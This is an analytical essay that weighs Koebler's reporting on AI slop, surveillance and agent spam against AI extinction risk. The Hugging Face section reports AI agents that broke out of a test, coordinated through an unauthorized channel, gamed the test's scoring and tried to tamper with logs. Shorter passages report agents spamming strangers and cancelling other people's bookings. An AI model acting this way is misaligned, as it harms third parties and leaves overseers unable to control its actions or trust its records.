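These studies leave little doubt that AI text is common and spreading. They give less support to Koebler's claim in the brute force article of a "near total collapse of the information ecosystem". Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most central sites and about 6% on government and university domains. Some of this text isn't slop, because the studies count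 a plumber's home page tidied up by a chatbot the same way as a spam farm's page. The studies also cover only text on public pages, so they aren't evidence for or against what Koebler says about images and video on Facebook and Instagram.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the amount of false text. The Decoder pointed out that they checked claims from only about 250 websites and looked only for statements that someone could clearly refute, so they would have missed vague or misleading writing. They also found that AI-written sites were more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and much more cheerful.

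### The effort of reading

Koebler's May 2026 essay *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* describes the effort of constantly wondering whether a person wrote something, a harm that is harder to count. When the host's introduction to a tax podcast began to sound like a chatbot, he stopped following it, wondered how much of the show AI had written, and turned it off. On a baseball forum he has read for decades, one member predicted that an injured player would need 10 to 18 months to recover, then admitted the estimate came from AI.

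The podcast host may have written every word, but the suspicion is itself a harm, and it can fall on people who never use AI. When Koebler asked friends in 2024 to send him AI images from their feeds, some sent videos of art students with paintings the students had made themselves.

Koebler cites a study in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, which found that people judge writing more harshly when they believe it came from AI, and that this is very hard to change. He takes it to confirm that he isn't alone in disliking AI writing. It does show that, but it also suggests that some of the dislike comes from the label, so readers may be annoyed by a paragraph they would have enjoyed under a human byline.

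According to Willison's summary, Koebler also says in the essay that AI is beginning to distort how people write. Bestvater and colleagues found that, in pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction had nearly tripled. But those pages mix human and AI writing, so the AI writing could account for the entire change. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of stylistic variety, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. With only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Koebler may be right about human prose, but testing his claim would take a large body of recent writing that people definitely wrote without AI.

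### Cocomelon and the evidence on jobs

*Cocomelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI* (Koebler, August 2026) covers changes to work at Moonbug, the studio behind the children's show *Cocomelon*. It describes two internal documents, a policy on generative AI and a "Studio AI Bible". These let artists use AI to make generic trees and furniture, change characters' outfits, and turn an existing two-dimensional character into a 3D view. They forbid using it to write song lyrics from scratch, and new characters must normally come from people. A Moonbug spokesperson told Koebler, "Today, generative AI is not used in episodes of our content."

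The documents are good evidence of the studio's plans, and Koebler treats them fairly, acknowledging that Moonbug takes much more care than the people who make slop. But he doesn't report that anyone lost a job. According to the policy, Moonbug can own the copyright only in what a human has created, which gives the studio a financial reason to keep its artists. That reason could weaken if the law changed, and it is weaker for background furniture than for the main characters.

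If AI does take over routine drawing, the first people affected may be those the studio never hires. National statistics offer some support for this worry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups of workers. It doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs, and the paper reports no widespread displacement.

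Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, at least in Canada. The two findings are compatible, because AI could be holding back a particular group of young workers without much affecting overall hiring. But neither provides much evidence about the artists and photographers Koebler worries about, because many of them work for themselves and would still count as employed if they lost half their audience to slop.

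### Undercover bots and license plates

Generative AI is central to one of Koebler's surveillance stories. In April 2025, he and Emanuel Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product from Massive Blue. The company sells AI personas with their own social media accounts and generated profile pictures. The personas chat with suspects while posing as, for example, an escort or a money launderer, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here*.

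The reporters obtained contracts, messages and a sales presentation through dozens of public records requests. These documents are strong evidence that police bought the product and that Massive Blue pitched it for use on protesters, but much weaker evidence of how it affected anyone. Criminal Legal News reported that the product had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024, and that the company wouldn't say how many it had contributed to. The police may have wasted their money, but the tool could still be harmful without leading to arrests, since a bot can gather information about protesters without their knowledge.

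The evidence about Flock's license plate cameras is better because police leave a record of each search. In 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (May 2025), Koebler and Joseph Cox analyzed logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. Officers around the country have to enter a reason for each search, and some typed "immigration" or "ICE". ICE, the federal immigration agency, had no contract with Flock. The reporters counted more than 4,000 searches that local police made at the federal government's request, as an informal favor, or with a possible immigration focus. The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* describes an independent review of the same data. The logs don't show how many searches led to arrest or deportation.

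License plate readers use image recognition, which is much older than ChatGPT and is not generative AI. The system's power comes mostly from the number of cameras and from letting police in one state search cameras in others. In a case that Koebler reported and Techdirt quoted, a Florida police officer needed only a login to look up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made a similar point about Flock's tools for finding vehicles that travel together. He wrote that such tracking is "older than AI" and that the National Security Agency did it with phone locations.

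Newer AI does add ways to search for people. Flock's FreeForm search lets an officer type a description such as "person on skateboard" and uses image recognition to find matches in the footage. Police have searched for people this way at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, and some searches mentioned the person's race. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reported that Flock had also built a tool that finds people by their patterns of movement, without a plate, a name or a suspected crime. Flock says it is still testing the tool.

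## How does this stance relate to fears of human extinction from AI?

Koebler has not said whether AI will kill everyone. In his article of September 15, 2026, he sets that question aside and writes about what AI agents are already doing to people's inboxes. A reader could agree with all of it and still be terrified of extinction, or dismiss the idea. The article doesn't show that agent spam deserves more attention than extinction.

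### Where the 10 percent came from

On September 7, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. The two posts drew about 200 million views between them, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. (Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, is the columnist with a fiancé at Anthropic.)

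Hubinger's figure is his personal judgment, and he didn't offer a calculation. He had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, before Claude existed, so the figure is hard to dismiss as advertising for a company that was about to sell shares. Coxon had just quit, so he was unlikely to be promoting his former employer.

Koebler's first sentence correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction is slightly above 10%. In the next paragraph, he says "a few Anthropic employees" are suggesting that AI is going to kill us all within ten years. That is a much stronger claim, because someone with Hubinger's estimate still thinks humanity will probably survive.

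### Kudzu and the other agents

In the September article, Koebler argues that AI used to be confined to a chat window, but people now give agents access to their email, phones and bank accounts. He cites Moltbot, a program that became popular for this earlier in the year. He grants that the models have improved, but says that for now it doesn't matter whether they reason or whether careless programmers are to blame when they go wrong. He seems right, because a system with an email account can bother strangers whether or not it understands what it writes.

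Koebler's main example is an AI agent called Kudzu, which emailed 404 Media in late August to dispute one of its articles. According to the email, Kudzu's owner had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but it had tried six markets and earned $0. Koebler did write about the email, but he found it long and incoherent and was puzzled that anyone would expect him to cover it.

Kudzu was a nuisance, but it failed at the one job its owner gave it, so it is a poor example of a powerful machine. Koebler also notes that such emails only *purport* to come from agents, since a person could have written any of them. The others he lists include a pitch from an "AI-operated record label" and an offer to check, for $399, which AI crawlers 404 Media's website blocks. Another sender boasted that its agents spend money and "no human approves any of it", which might be true but is also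 a sales pitch.

Stronger evidence appeared the same afternoon. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, by Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg (2026), describes iLands, a platform where people set up agents that offer paid services. The agents can spend their earnings on the computing they need to keep running. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, told the reporters he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them requesting money in some way. Ernie Smith had already complained of receiving half a dozen in two days in *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), published in his newsletter, Tedium. The founder of iLands apologized to Sebo and said a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails.

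These reports confirm that the spam is real and reaches people outside 404 Media, but they don't establish that agents are "ruining the internet" for everyone. Koebler acknowledges that technology journalists have been affected most, and a professor who writes about whether AI is conscious is an obvious person for an agent to contact. People in unrelated jobs might get much less of it. The nuisance continued in October, when Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, complained of a flood of AI-generated emails begging for help that 404 Media can't give.

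The September 11 "Behind the Blog" column, "How to Talk About AI Doom", is not safe evidence of Koebler's opinion of the extinction debate, because Maiberg may have written the part on doom. Cole and Cox wrote about other subjects in the column, so that part is by either Maiberg or Koebler.

### Does certainty settle what matters more?

Koebler's headline compares a 100% chance of something bad with a 10% chance of something much worse. It is a good joke, but read as an argument about priorities, it leaves out the size of the harms.

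People often compare such risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths, for example, comes to 800 million expected deaths. This figure is a rough guide to how much weight the risk should get, not a prediction of how many people will die.

If agents wasted an hour a week for every person on Earth for ten years, which is far more than anyone has shown, the loss would be 520 hours each, or about 4.2 trillion hours in total. If each of the 800 million expected deaths takes away 40 years of life, the extinction risk comes to about 280 trillion hours, or 67 times the certain harm.

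The comparison is crude because it treats an hour spent deleting spam as equal to an hour of life lost. Losing the hour of life is worse, so the real gap is probably wider. But Koebler also reports on surveillance and lost work, which are worse than annoyance and belong in any full account of present harms. The comparison is meant only to show that a harm isn't more important just because we are certain of it.

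Only strong doubt about the 10% could reverse the result. In this example, the two harms are equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.15%, or one in 670, so halving Hubinger's estimate isn't nearly enough. In an older survey, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence, which would still mean 400 million expected deaths. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can reasonably worry more about spam.

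A much better chance of fixing present harms could also reverse this conclusion. Suppose a group could get rid of a tenth of the agent nuisance. To do as much good by working on extinction, they would have to reduce the risk from 10% to about 9.985%. Nobody knows how to tell whether a particular research project has achieved such a small reduction, and some projects might do nothing or make things worse. Hubinger himself wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which could be taken to mean either that more work would be wasted or that it is badly needed.

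Koebler doesn't dispute the 10% or argue that present harms are easier to fix. If anything, he expects them to get "much worse". The article on iLands gives some support to the idea that present harms are easier to fix, since the company added an unsubscribe link within days of the complaints, but he and Maiberg don't use this to argue about priorities.

Another defense of Koebler's choice of subject doesn't depend on the 10%. His expertise is in platforms and public records, so he may well do more good by reporting on spam and license plate cameras than by writing another column about extinction, even if extinction is the bigger problem. But that wouldn't give everyone else a reason to stop worrying about extinction.

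*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risk, addresses the more general dispute by responding to critics who want to set extinction aside in favor of immediate risks. These include the editors of *Nature*, who urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its title expresses the usual reply, that the larger the possible catastrophe, the lower the probability at which people should start paying attention. On that principle, critics need to explain why the probability of extinction is too low to warrant attention, which they can't do by pointing to existing harms.

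### Does extinction talk distract people?

Others have argued against extinction talk much more directly than Koebler. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept the day before Koebler's article, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Koebler's article has a similar mood but does not claim that extinction talk distracts people from these harms.

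The claim is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans but including 1,500 people from Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

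Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants rated immediate harms such as bias, false information and job losses as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a slight rise instead, well within the range of chance. Together, the results are decent evidence against a large effect on what people worry about, but they don't rule out a small one.

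The experiments are much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but reporters have limited time and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. Five headlines are also very different from a week in which, as Koebler put it, "much of society" was focused on extinction. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. This may have taken time away from issues like police surveillance or spam, but neither the experiments nor Koebler's reporting can show whether it did.

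Koebler's own article is a small counterexample. The extinction debate gave him a headline and an opening for a story about junk email.

### The quarrel over AI skeptics

Newton's December 2024 essay *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divided opinion into two camps, "AI is fake and sucks" and "AI is real and dangerous". He thought the second was basically right. He complained that skeptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers kept raising the ceiling, in a passage that Max Read quotes in his newsletter.

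Dave Karpf, who calls himself an AI skeptic, replied that this was glib. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* distinguishes two ways a new technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but on a much larger scale and with unexpected results, or institutions can come to depend on it even though it doesn't work. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, but its error rates were always too high. Karpf thinks skeptics who warn about this kind of failure have identified a real danger, and that "it's all fake" poorly describes what they believe.

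Neither Newton nor Karpf was writing about Koebler, and Karpf's reply doesn't mention him. By Read's account, Newton mentioned the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus but conceded that Marcus didn't exactly hold the view Newton was criticizing.

On capabilities, Newton has turned out to be more right than his critics. Karpf credited Marcus for predicting that bigger models would bring diminishing returns, which looked reasonable when OpenAI's next model was late but looks much less so after the mathematics of autumn 2026. But Karpf's other main argument doesn't depend on how capable models can become. He thinks people should scrutinize a prediction more closely the more money and power are behind it, because a billionaire's forecast can block a rival project or win a government contract even if it never comes true.

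Newton's complaint mostly doesn't apply to Koebler in 2026, since he grants that the models have improved. In Karpf's terms, the trouble at iLands is largely the first kind of failure. The agents were built to look for paid work, and they did, in thousands of directions at once judging by the complaints. Karpf says this kind of worry is effectively Newton's "AI is real and dangerous". So despite his scorn, Koebler may be closer to the camp Newton approved of than to the one Newton attacked, though he doesn't go as far as warning of extinction.

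Read allowed for this sort of position in an interview, CJR's *Q&A* (2025). He wants journalists to stop using the term AGI because it has no agreed meaning, but says they can do so "without saying that AI doesn't work".

### Accelerationists

Accelerationists, at the opposite end of the extinction debate, want to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most regulation as an obstacle. Koebler opposes them, but for reasons that have little to do with safety.

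In April 2025, Koebler and Maiberg published *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* in 404 Media. "Decel" is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down. The article begins with the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" blamed regulation for holding back human ingenuity. It argues that Andreessen's side backed a president whose policies damaged their cause. Maiberg confirmed on that week's 404 Media podcast, *The FBI Secretly Ran a Massive Money Laundering Ring*, that he wrote the article's line about accelerationists shooting off their toes with a sniper rifle.

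Koebler himself talked mostly about trade on the podcast. He said that tariffs cut American companies off from foreign ideas and manufacturing, and that tariffs that change daily are worse than regulation because businesses can't plan around them. He called Trump "undoubtedly decelerationist". He also described the belief that stopping climate change requires a race toward a technological utopia, but said he wasn't endorsing it and thought the matter was far more complex.

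People worried about extinction fear that accelerationists will succeed, whereas Koebler and Maiberg mocked accelerationists for failing. Koebler's dislike of them is therefore very weak evidence of whether he thinks AI development should slow down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The two concerns overlap most clearly in an incident that Koebler mentions only in passing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

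OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

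For Koebler's purposes, this is a present harm. Agents on the internet damaged a company that had nothing to do with their task, and people can object to that without a theory of superintelligence. He could have emphasized it much more, since it is a far more serious example than Kudzu.

The incident matters to people who fear extinction because the agents coordinated, escaped the limits their developer had set, and tried to interfere with the records of what they had done. Those abilities would make a much more capable system hard to control. But a better test score is far from human extinction, and the investigators still had records to examine afterward. The break-in is a reason to take Hubinger's warning more seriously, but it does little to show whether 10% is the right number.

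It also resembles the case of the man whose agent canceled other people's gym bookings. In both cases, agents pursued a goal at the expense of people who hadn't agreed to take part. But the gym customer got what he asked for, while OpenAI had tried to prevent what happened.

Some remedies would therefore address both concerns, such as giving agents fewer permissions, monitoring what they do, and making someone liable for the damage. Others would help with only one. An unsubscribe link wouldn't stop 700 agents from breaking into a company, and research on aligning superintelligence won't reduce the unwanted email Sebo gets this year.

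### Taking AI seriously without putting extinction first

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out a more developed position that has something in common with Koebler's. It sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as the time organizations need to change. Many AI executives take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks, expecting superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and his coauthors want to take both seriously.

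They would probably agree with Koebler that what people and institutions do with AI matters at least as much as what the models can do. But unlike Koebler, they say plainly that advanced AI is transformative and could bring broad benefits. He mostly complains, while they have a program of many defenses against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of these defenses, and they call resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected. The essay announces their new research organization, which gives them an interest in finding the subject neglected, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

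Koebler and Maiberg begin their article on iLands with a good example of resilience, though they don't use the word. Spam once threatened to make email useless, until Google and other providers largely solved the problem. The same could happen with agents.

However, email providers could learn from years of bad spam because everyone survived it. This kind of resilience works for most of the harms Koebler reports, and probably for some large disasters too. It can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, so defenses against it have to work beforehand.
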